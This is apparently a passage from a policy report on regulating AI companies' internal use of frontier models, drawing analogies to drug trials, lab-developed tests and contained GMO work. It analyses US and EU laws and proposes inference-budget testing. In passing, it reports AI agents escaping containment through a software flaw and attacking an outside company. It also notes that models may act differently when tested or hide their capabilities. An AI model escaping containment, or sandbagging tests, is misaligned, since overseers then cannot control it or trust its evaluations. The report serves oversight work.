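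- stop if one volunteer has a serious reaction, or two in the same group have severe ones, that the drug may have caused;
- have a written decision from the review group before moving to the next stage.

The guideline allows exceptions if the sponsor justifies them, but warns against compromising safety to get data faster. A sponsor that wants less time to review results before raising the dose must submit a formal amendment to the trial. TGN1412 later returned to human trials at far lower doses.

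### Medical tests that a laboratory makes for itself

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The laboratory sells the results but keeps the test itself. A hospital might build its own genetic test for a rare disease because no company thinks one is worth selling. Such a test resembles an AI model that a company keeps permanently as a tool for its own engineers.

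For decades, the FDA maintained that tests designed and used within a single laboratory were medical devices under a 1976 law, but it generally chose not to enforce the device requirements. The main law governing these laboratories was the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). CLIA inspectors review a laboratory's staff, procedures and quality control. They check that a test measures accurately, but not whether the measurement reliably indicates anything about a patient's illness.

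In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule to end this arrangement. It added a few words to its definition of a diagnostic product to explicitly include products made by laboratories. The agency planned to phase in the duties over four years. Laboratories would first have had to report harm and keep complaint files, then register their tests, and later submit many new ones for review before use. The FDA argued that in-house tests had changed since 1976, with large companies now running complex tests on samples from patients across the country. It also argued that a wrong result could do the same harm whether the test came from a manufacturer or a laboratory.

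Laboratories objected that the rule would make improving tests slower and more expensive, and that some patients would lose access to tests. The FDA had tried to limit these effects by largely exempting existing tests from advance review, along with some tests for needs that no approved product met. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology challenged the rule in court.

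On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule. The court held that the law on devices covers physical goods, and that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service that staff perform using such goods. It also noted that Congress had written a separate law, CLIA, for laboratories. The FDA did not appeal and restored the old definition in September 2025.

The ruling was about the FDA's authority, not about whether in-house tests are safe enough without FDA review. The FDA reasonably argued that the risk was the same, but it lost because the statute was about goods. AI regulators could face the same problem if a company argues that its internal model is a research method or a way of working, not a product. Lawmakers who want to cover internal use should say so in the statute.

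The EU wrote its rule for in-house tests into legislation. Article 5(5) of its 2017 regulation on diagnostic devices, known as the IVDR, exempts tests that a health institution makes and uses itself from most requirements, although the basic safety and performance standards still apply. The institution has to meet several conditions:

- It does not transfer the test to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the test under a quality management system, and its laboratory meets the relevant standard for medical laboratories.
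- It explains in its records why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the test, confirms that it meets the basic standards, and justifies any exceptions.
- It gives the authorities information on request, reviews its experience with the test and corrects problems.

For tests in the highest risk class, the institution also needs detailed records of their design, manufacture and performance. National authorities can inspect institutions and restrict particular kinds of test. The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, though the regulation doesn't define "industrial scale".

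The requirement to explain why a product on the market won't do would be new for most AI companies. A risk officer could adopt it without waiting for a law, by asking staff who want the strongest unreleased model to explain why the public one isn't good enough for the task. That would probably be easy for a difficult research problem and harder for routine code. The EU has had trouble with this requirement, and in 2024 postponed it until the end of 2030. The limit on industrial scale would also be awkward for a company that runs 10,000 copies of a model at once.

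### Modified microbes: duties that come with the work

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers the "contained use" of modified micro-organisms, whether or not anyone plans to sell them. Contained use includes modifying the micro-organisms and then growing, storing, transporting or destroying them behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. An equivalent rule for AI would apply from the start of training and for as long as the company kept the model's weights.

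The user first assesses the risk and places the work in one of four classes, from no or negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4). Each class requires a matching level of containment. If the user is unsure which class applies, the stricter measures normally apply until there is enough evidence to relax them. The user also notifies the national authority before using a laboratory for such work for the first time. What happens next depends on the class:

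- Class 1 work can proceed without further notices, but the user keeps a record of each risk assessment for the authority.
- Class 2 work needs a notice. It can start immediately if the laboratory has already met the requirements for class 2 or higher. Otherwise the user waits up to 45 days for an objection.
- Class 3 and 4 work needs written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if the laboratory has already met the requirements for work of that class or higher, and 90 days otherwise.

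Most work falls into the lower classes. Austria, for example, received 237 notifications between June 2009 and June 2014, of which only six were for class 3 work and none for class 4. The directive has simpler procedures and shorter notification periods than the original 1990 version, according to biosafety.be's *EU Regulatory Framework*. European lawmakers therefore reduced delays while keeping control of the riskier work.

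A user who learns something important about the risk, or changes the work in a way that could significantly affect it, must inform the authority. The authority can then change the conditions, suspend the work or end it. If a failure of containment could cause serious danger, an emergency plan must be in place before work starts. After an accident, the user must immediately tell the authority what escaped, how much of it and what has been done in response.

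The public learns more about work with modified organisms than about drug trials. Users of these organisms cannot keep secret the general nature of the organism, where the work takes place, the risk class or the containment measures. The European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2023), a public report covering 2019 to 2021, has sections on inspections, accidents and public consultation.

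Organisms already on the market are exempt if they have passed a comparable environmental assessment. According to the environmental law database Ecolex, the exemption applies only if the user follows any conditions attached to the permission to sell them. As with drugs, releasing a product does not automatically permit riskier uses of it elsewhere.

### The rules side by side

The table separates the American and European rules for in-house tests because they now differ so much. The American column shows the rules after the 2025 ruling and leaves out state law.

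| | Drug trials, US | In-house tests, US | In-house tests, EU | Modified microbes, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Giving a person an unapproved drug, or using an approved one in a riskier way | Testing patients' samples | Making and using a test inside a health institution | Creating, storing or using the organism in containment |
| What the user files | An IND, amendments, safety reports and annual reports | An application for a laboratory certificate | A public declaration, and records on request | A notice of the premises, then notices or requests for consent, depending on class |
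| How long the user waits | 30 days at the start; no fixed wait for amendments | No federal wait for each test | No wait under the regulation | From no wait to 90 days, depending on class |
| Who can stop the work | The FDA, the review board or the sponsor | The federal agency that certifies laboratories | The national authority | The national authority |
| What the public learns | Little from the FDA; a registry lists most later trials | Little about individual tests | Which tests an institution makes, and whether they meet the basic standards | The organism's general nature, location, class and containment |

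### What AI regulators could borrow

The most useful idea is probably that a higher dose counts as a new use. For an AI model, the dose would include the inference budget, the number of copies running at once and their permissions. The company would set a maximum for each in a written plan and would have to amend the plan before exceeding any of them. For example, a plan for the small run of OpenAI's o3 preview would not have covered the large one. As under the drug rules, the company could act on the amendment as soon as it had notified the regulator and an independent internal board had agreed.

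Companies could also copy the practice of starting with one subject by running one agent under close observation, then ten, then a hundred, and reviewing the results each time. Testing one agent would not be enough, because it would not have shown what OpenAI's agents would do together. Drug trials have a similar problem with repeated doses, which can build up in the body. The European Medicines Agency asks sponsors to review the evidence from single doses before giving multiple ones.

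The time between steps should depend on how long harm takes to appear and how long staff need to notice it. In the Northwick Park drug trial, volunteers were dosed ten minutes apart, which was far too short because the reaction took an hour to appear. AI companies would also have to allow for delays in reading logs. Anthropic's January break-in, for example, went unnoticed until August.

Stopping rules would also be valuable if the company wrote them before the work began. After its software store crashed in July, OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding the agents' messages. In a drug trial, a sponsor that hits a stopping rule can restart without a formal amendment only if its review reaches a conclusion that the protocol already allows for. Such a review seems unlikely to have cleared OpenAI's restart while the cause was still unknown.

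### Where the analogy is weak

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell discuss approval regulation for AI. Under this kind of regulation, the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes its permission depend at least partly on the results. Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI badly because the regulated product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many different actors take part in building and using a model.

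Their last reason applies less to internal use, because one company normally builds the model, runs it and employs its users. But the product is even harder to define. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system has no release schedule and no customers who need a stable version. Staff can keep retraining it on company data and connecting it to other systems, some of which may change it in turn. A drug's manufacturing process may change during a trial, but its active ingredient usually stays the same.

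If a company produced a new version every week and each one needed a 30-day wait, its staff would always be working with a model at least four weeks old. It would be better to approve a range of versions and uses at once. The EU directive does something similar for laboratories, which notify regulators of their premises once and can then do low-risk work without asking again. Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including one that contains AI. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This approach requires the regulator to know in advance roughly what the changes will do, which is reasonable for small updates, but a larger training run can produce abilities that nobody predicted.

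The lack of agreed endpoints is a more serious problem for decisions on release than for early internal use. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures, such as survival or tumour size. A general-purpose model has no single condition to treat, and experts don't agree on which test results would show that it is safe. But in phase 1, the FDA focuses on whether the trial is safe for participants and doesn't require proof of benefit. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether a particular plan for internal use is safe, without deciding whether to approve the model as a whole.

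Even good endpoints can miss harm that appears late. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals had tolerated at a hundred times the doses given to people. In an early study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks with no sign of liver damage at first. In the 13th week of a later trial, a patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped giving the drug, but seven more patients became severely ill, and five of them died. A short test before internal use can likewise miss problems that appear only after staff let a model work unattended for days. OpenAI's usual tests missed the problems with its long-running model.

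An AI model's behaviour can depend on whether its instructions and surroundings look like a test, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. A series of clean test results is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug.

The drug rules also assume that most of the danger falls on people who have agreed to take part, but Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. The FDA faced a similar issue with gene therapy and transplants from animals, because infections might spread from patients to the public. BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure* reports that the agency proposed to publish data from these trials for that reason, although it usually keeps trial data secret. The argument applies at least as well to AI models that can harm outsiders, so the secrecy of drug trials is a poor precedent for them.

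The microbe directive fits better on this point because its purpose is to protect people outside the laboratory from something that can escape and multiply. But its classes rest on long experience with known organisms and physical barriers, and AI companies have no comparable evidence about which level of containment is enough for which model. Unlike microbes, AI agents can also look for ways out, and OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about. A regulator could sort models into classes now, but should be ready to move them between classes often.

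### The cost to useful research

There is a strong case that such rules slow down valuable work. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments to US drug law, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked, had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half. Later researchers questioned how much of the decline the law had caused, because the output of new drugs had also fallen in Britain. But few dispute that the requirements made drugs slower and more expensive to develop.

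In a more recent example, the FDA required US laboratories in February 2020 to obtain emergency authorisation before using their own in-house coronavirus tests, although it normally left such tests alone. The rule was meant to prevent inaccurate tests, but it contributed to a severe shortage of tests as the virus began to spread. The government's test kits were faulty, and for several weeks few Americans could get tested. The FDA relaxed its policy on 29 February.

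For AI, the delay could be long compared with the time a model spends inside a company. A 30-day wait would have taken up most of the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, and a 90-day wait would have outlasted that period. Some of the work lost to the wait would have been safety research.

Most of this evidence is about waiting for approval, however, and is less relevant to rules that require a notice and allow work to start unless somebody objects. A company could file its plan during training, so that the waiting period ends around the time the model becomes useful. It could also begin with a small group of testers under strict limits, as in a phase 1 drug trial, and learn about the model without giving it to everyone. Review time would then be concentrated on large budgets, broad permissions and models with dangerous abilities.

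Companies would still have to write the plans, and the regulator would need enough technical staff to read them within a few weeks and recognise the dangerous ones. Without that staff, dangerous plans could go ahead because the regulator had not objected. For early internal use, a short notice period with a power to stop the work quickly is still easier to defend than full approval, because the regulator would not have to prove in advance that a model is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

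## Deciding which internal models and uses the rules cover

A company needs to know which new uses of a model require notice. Four legal texts matter most for AI models that are not on sale: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the EU's AI Act, and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. For each text, an overseer can check whether it covers the developer, the model and the use. If it leaves out any of the three, it usually doesn't apply.

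Kwon and Casper compared the four texts and found similar gaps in all four. The texts often leave it unclear whether their rules cover a model that only staff use. Companies assess models at fixed points, or when they decide that something important has changed, but an internal system can change every day. Regulators also can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

As of December 2026, two of the four texts are in force. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, the start date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Senators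 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill in September 2025. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| | Developer | Model | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Anyone who trains a model above the compute line; most internal-use duties also require revenue above $500 million | General-purpose, more than 10^26 training operations | Covered by name, but "extensively" has no definition |
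| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California, with a link to New York | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU, AI Act | Anyone who places a model on the EU market or puts an AI system into service there | General-purpose; extra duties above 10^25 operations or if the Commission designates the model | Probably covered for most business uses in the EU, but disputed |
| Federal bill | Anyone who develops an advanced system for interstate or foreign commerce | 10^26 training operations | Developer must hand over material on request; the ban on non-compliant deployment does not apply |

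### Which developers the laws cover

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. Only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework and assess the risks of internal use.

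The revenue test protects small companies, but it works badly for internal use because a company that keeps everything internal is the most likely to have no revenue. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors could train a model above the line, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. It would be a frontier developer, but not a large one, so the main internal-use duties would not apply.

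New York's provisions are nearly identical to California's, according to Kwon and Casper, but apply only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". New York also requires large developers to register before they develop or run a frontier model there. California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

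Whether the EU AI Act covers a developer depends on whether it places a model on the EU market or puts an AI system into service in the EU, not on where it is based. A Californian company can therefore come under the Act because of the AI its engineers in Paris use.

The federal bill would cover anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and research for a commercial product arguably qualifies. The developer would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights on request. But officials must first know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators often can't demand the facts that would show whether a company is covered, such as how much compute it used, until they have shown that it is covered. A company could run a very capable internal system for years before anyone made a request.

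### Which models the laws cover

All four texts use training compute to identify the most capable models. In California, the count includes compute used for later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a company can't keep a model below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether a model still in training counts as a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If staff begin to use a model after 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations, a lawyer could argue that it is not a frontier model yet. Counting the planned total is safer, because companies do use models before training ends, as OpenAI did in September.

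The EU sets two thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for risks from the most capable models, and its provider has to assess and reduce those risks. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

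The 10^25 threshold is now too low and the 10^26 threshold is too high. The EU's 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had not committed to a change.

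California's threshold of 10^26 training operations excludes some of the best models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those are not frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic is very probably still a frontier developer, since "most" leaves room for at least one larger model, but duties that attach to a particular model would not apply to the smaller ones. The same would happen in the EU if the Commission simply raised its threshold to 10^26.

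Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Inference compute is a separate problem, because it can make a model more capable without further training. In *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had also trained the model to reason well, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute. But it does show that a model well under the threshold can perform like one that regulators would want to examine.

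Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* warned that inference scaling could break the whole approach of using thresholds. His October 2025 update, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says that it may complicate the approach. The milder wording seems right for public products, since few customers will pay a thousand times the normal price. An AI company is much more likely to run a model at that expense, because it has its own chips and a few problems that are worth a great deal to it.

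### Which uses count in California and New York

Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Giving the model to an outside assessor doesn't count, because the definition excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving it to selected partners for their own work probably counts. If Mythos Preview was above the compute threshold, its limited release to cybersecurity partners was a deployment under California's law, even though the public could not buy it.

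A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". For models kept inside the company, the meaning of "extensively" is disputed, and neither state explains it. Kwon and Casper list several possible meanings, including how long staff use the model, how much they use it and how far they rely on its output.

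OpenAI's September run would clearly have qualified if "extensively" referred to total computation, but it might not have if the word referred to the number of employees, since a small team can direct 10,000 agents. A risk officer should define the term in the framework to include the number of agents and their permissions as well as the number of staff.

Kwon and Casper treat the word "extensively" as the threshold for regulated internal use, but the California text is somewhat stricter. The word appears only in the item about reviewing assessments before a decision. A separate item requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", with no minimum amount of use. The duty to send the state summaries of assessments of that risk has no minimum either. A company that considers its use too small to count as extensive therefore still has to explain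 how it manages the risk.

### "Own use" and research in the EU

The EU Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. The most detailed case that it covers such use comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, which he revised in 2026. His argument has three steps:

1. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives a coding agent to its staff in Paris seems to do exactly that.
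2. This wording covers AI systems, whereas the Act covers general-purpose models only once a company has placed them on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, closes most of that gap. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
3. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work. Adding them makes it part of a system, so most serious internal use would be covered.

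He also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the weaker systems but not the stronger ones.

The best objection is in Recital 97 itself, which exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, although a company's lawyers would probably start with it. He argues elsewhere that a recital can't override an article of the Act, but that doesn't settle this dispute because the main way internal models come under the Act depends on the same recital.

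The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Its guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on this view. A model that writes code for a product on sale would probably be covered, while one that only proves theorems probably would not. The case is less clear for a model that helps to build the next commercial model. The company could say the help wasn't essential because it would have managed without it, only more slowly, but that would be hard to believe if its models write most of its code.

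Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external, so it ends when staff start using the system for real work. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a provider has "specifically developed" and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that staff also use for product work would meet neither condition, because it wasn't developed specifically for research and isn't used solely for it.

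The meaning of "scientific" is less clear, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research happens under controlled conditions in quantities below one tonne a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. For AI, he suggests looking at both scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, as would examining a model's internals to see how it computes its answers. Using AI to run the company's chips more efficiently, or to improve the training of its next product, would be product-oriented and therefore covered.

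The comparison with chemicals is helpful but not decisive. As Pistillo admits, the particle collider at CERN is enormous but still scientific. Scientific research is also much broader under the EU's data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. The purpose of research can also be hard to determine, because a discovery about how models work may end up in a product a year later.

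A company could also rely on Article 3(63). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it doesn't require the research to be scientific. The company could argue that this period never ends for a model it never releases. Pistillo would answer that a company's own use already counts as placing the model on the market, but that is the point in dispute, and he still calls the coverage of internal use an open question. A company that relies on a research exemption should at least be able to show that nobody uses the model for anything else.

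### What "deploy" means in the federal bill

The federal bill would forbid companies from deploying an advanced system without complying with its evaluation programme. But it defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". As Kwon and Casper explain, a company that kept its model in-house would have to take part in the programme but would not be subject to the ban.

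This result is odd because the bill directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which can happen before release. Congress could fix this by also barring companies from large-scale internal use of models unless they comply, but it would have to define "large-scale" more clearly than the states have defined "extensively".

### One model under four laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris. It has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. It then trains another with 5 × 10^25 and never releases it. Engineers in all three offices use the new model, at 1,000 times the usual inference budget, to design experiments for the company's next product.

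Ord's rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the training compute that would match the model with its extra inference. The model was trained with 10^25.7 operations, and the thousandfold increase in inference adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 orders of magnitude. The total is 10^27.8, or about 6 × 10^27 operations, some 60 times California's threshold. The real gain could be far smaller. But even if the first tenfold increase in inference were worth only a threefold increase in training compute, and the rest added nothing, the result would be 1.5 × 10^26, still above the threshold.

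Under California's rules, the company is a large frontier developer because of its revenue and its other model. The new model has only half the training compute it would need to count as a frontier model, so the internal-use duties don't apply to it, whatever its inference budget. They would apply if the company used more than another 5 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

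The New York office provides the link to the state, but the result is almost certainly the same as in California, because New York's law follows California's closely.

**European Union.** The model's training compute is five times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The engineers in Paris use the model for product-oriented research, so the Act covers it on Pistillo's reading and probably on the Commission's. If the company cut off the Paris office's access, the case for coverage would be weaker, though the Act also applies when staff in the EU use a system's output. Once the model is covered, the budget matters because a large increase in inference compute can require a new assessment under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

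The federal bill would not cover the model, because training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. If the company had used twice the training compute, it would have to hand over material on request but could keep using the model internally.

Only the EU's rules cover this model, and only on a disputed reading. California's rules would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and used internally at the normal budget, although by the same rule of thumb it would perform like a model with about a thirtieth of the first model's effective compute. A risk officer who finds that no law applies should therefore still put the model through the company's own safety framework.

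### Other ways to decide what is covered

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that training compute is still useful for a first screening but is not enough on its own. Compute is fairly easy to measure, and screening by it spares most researchers any paperwork. Lawmakers could add several other triggers, all of which have drawbacks.

**Measured capability** is the trigger closest to what people worry about. A law could apply once a model passes a test of hacking, for example, or of the ability to deceive its overseers. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 operations already works partly like this. The easiest way to avoid this trigger is to test badly. Caparelli Piochi notes that smaller models with extended reasoning can beat models fourteen times larger at standard settings, so a company could get a reassuring result by testing on a small compute budget. It could also train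 the model to do well on the particular tests that regulators use, or the model might hide what it can do. Ordinary research would be heavily burdened if everyone had to test before knowing whether the law applies. Exempting models below a low compute threshold would spare most universities.

**Research spending** would select whole companies rather than individual models. It would cover a start-up that escapes California's main duties because it has no revenue, and it would rely on accounts that auditors already check. Few university groups would come near a limit of, for example, $1 billion a year. A company could try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries or having a partner pay for its computers. Counting affiliates together, as California does for revenue, would stop the simpler versions. Spending doesn't show which of a company's models is dangerous, so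 harmless projects at a large company would need paperwork unless a second test excluded them. A small team with a much better algorithm might also stay under the limit.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it is used for **privileged tasks**, whether or not customers can use it too. These tasks materially shape a developer's research or infrastructure, and include AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. Defining internal deployment by task is sensible, because a public model that can change the training code is more worrying than a secret one that only summarises meetings.

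But the definition would miss some of the most important cases. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was mathematics, which is not on the list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, not running evaluations for the company. Charnock and colleagues expect that a model only its developer can use will also do privileged work. They are probably right, but a company could keep such a model away from that work or describe the work differently. Complying with the definition would also take a lot of work, because much of the everyday programming at an AI company involves core systems, and safety researchers would have to report on their own experiments.

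**Basing coverage on the size of the inference budget** would directly address the worked example. Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to a model, backed by logs that an auditor can check. For internal use, a company could too easily avoid a per-call limit by dividing a problem among many agents. OpenAI's 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes came to about 13 million per agent. The limit would have to cover the whole project, including every agent and failed attempt.

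Kwon and Casper suggest applying the rules above a threshold of cumulative inference compute, which would be harder to manipulate than a description of what the model is for. But compute may not indicate risk very well. Anthropic's August run on the Riemann hypothesis used about one four-thousandth as many tokens as OpenAI's, so a threshold set for the larger run would have missed it. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a lot of routine coding.

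Ord objects that counting inference means regulating the use of a model instead of the model itself, which is harder. This is a serious problem when millions of customers use a product, but less so when one company runs the model on its own computers and already tracks what each project costs. He also suggests a simpler rule that would cover models above 10^26 operations, plus those above a lower line such as 10^24 if their developers trained them to benefit from heavy inference. This rule would cover the model in the example, but also many cheaper models that nobody runs on a large budget.

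Measuring inference also raises a problem of trust. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial technology for fifteen of them was already in use. But those ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates, and when a model is used internally, the company under oversight is also the one measuring the inference.

The most workable approach is probably to select companies by their research spending and require an assessment when one of them gives a model privileged work or a project budget well above what the company has tested. Training compute could remain an additional trigger. Capability tests would determine how strict the safeguards should be, but not whether the law applies. This approach would leave nearly all academic research alone, but it would miss a small company with an unusually good idea.

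### When a changed model counts as a new one

Staff rarely use exactly the model that the company assessed, because they keep retraining internal models and changing what those models are connected to, and may make several versions for different teams. California leaves each company to explain when a model is "substantially modified", and the explanation matters mainly for models the company releases. The EU's Code of Practice is better because it lists additional tools and increased inference compute as possible reasons to update an assessment, but the company still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

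Kwon and Casper describe how small changes can escape such rules. A company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and adds tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report.

If another company modifies a general-purpose model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold would be a poor main test for a developer's own changes. For the model in the worked example, it would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, while training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of that.

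Charnock and colleagues favour an idea from Delaney and colleagues, that a company should report again when a change invalidates its published argument that internal use is safe. They would also require a report on any new privileged task, even if the company thinks its old argument covers it. This is a good principle, but staff need something more concrete to apply on an ordinary working day. A company could treat a model as new when:

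- further training has improved its results on dangerous-capability tests by more than a set margin, or has used more than a set amount of compute;
- someone has removed or weakened its refusals, its monitoring or other safeguards;
- it gets a kind of access that the assessment did not consider, such as the internet, the training code or the power to start other agents;
- a project will exceed the largest inference budget or number of agents in the assessment;
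- it takes on a new privileged task.

The last three change how the model is used but not its weights, so the company might need to redo only part of the assessment. Fixing a software bug or adding a few employees from a team that already has access should not count at all. Otherwise staff would spend their time on forms and might start to avoid reporting the changes that matter.

The company should compare each new version of a model with the last one that was fully assessed, not with the version just before it. If weekly fine-tuning adds 2% of the original training compute, each week's change looks minor, but the total passes a third of the original compute in week 17. Each variant also needs its own record, because a team that copies an assessed model and removes its safeguards has created an unassessed model.

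## Testing a model at the computing budget it will really be given

Even after a risk officer has identified which models and uses need an assessment, testers may give a model a much smaller computing budget than its users will. If testers allow $10 of inference compute per task and researchers then spend $100,000 on a single problem, the test result may be accurate for a $10 budget but give almost no information about what the model can do for those researchers.

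A better test produces a curve that shows how the model's success rate changes with the amount spent. As with rising doses in a drug trial, testers go up in steps and look at the results each time:

1. Find the largest inference budget that anyone in the company uses on one project, or could use without further permission.
2. Choose tasks that bear on the hazards and are hard enough that the model fails many of them.
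3. Run the tasks at several budgets, each perhaps ten times the last, with the tools that staff have.
4. Plot the share of tasks solved against cost, on a logarithmic scale so that each tenfold increase has the same width.
5. If the top budget is too expensive for a full test, extend the curve to it and run a few tasks there as a check.
6. State the result as a range, and note whether the curve was still rising where the tests stopped.
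7. Write down in advance which changes will force a retest.

### The largest budget in use

The company's own accounts are the best place to start when setting a test's budget, because they show how much computing a whole project used, including checking the answers. A test that gave one agent 50 million tokens would allow more than each of OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the whole project used at least 2,600 times as many tokens as that test would allow.

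A company can't safely judge the risk of misuse from past spending, because what matters is how much an employee could spend before anybody asked questions. Ord notes that a thief who wants only a few answers, such as information about biological weapons, doesn't need to run a stolen model at scale. The same is true of a malicious employee, who could put a large budget into one question. If the company can't afford to test at the highest budget its systems allow, it can cap the budget at the highest level it has tested, which costs far less than running a bigger test.

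### Choosing the tasks

A company that lets a model review training code should test whether the model finds planted flaws, and a company worried about hacking should test the model on hacking tasks. The tasks also have to be hard enough that a larger computing budget could improve the model's score. If the model solves nearly all of them on the smallest budget, testing it on larger ones is pointless.

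Longer tasks need larger budgets. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and nobody knows whether it holds outside software and hacking, but it gives testers a rough idea of the smallest budget worth trying. If a task would take a person a week and a model fails it with ten million tokens, the failure is almost no evidence that the model can't do the task.

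New tasks of that length are expensive to make, because people have to do them first to show how hard they are. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take specialists 3,200 hours. That could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone had tested a model.

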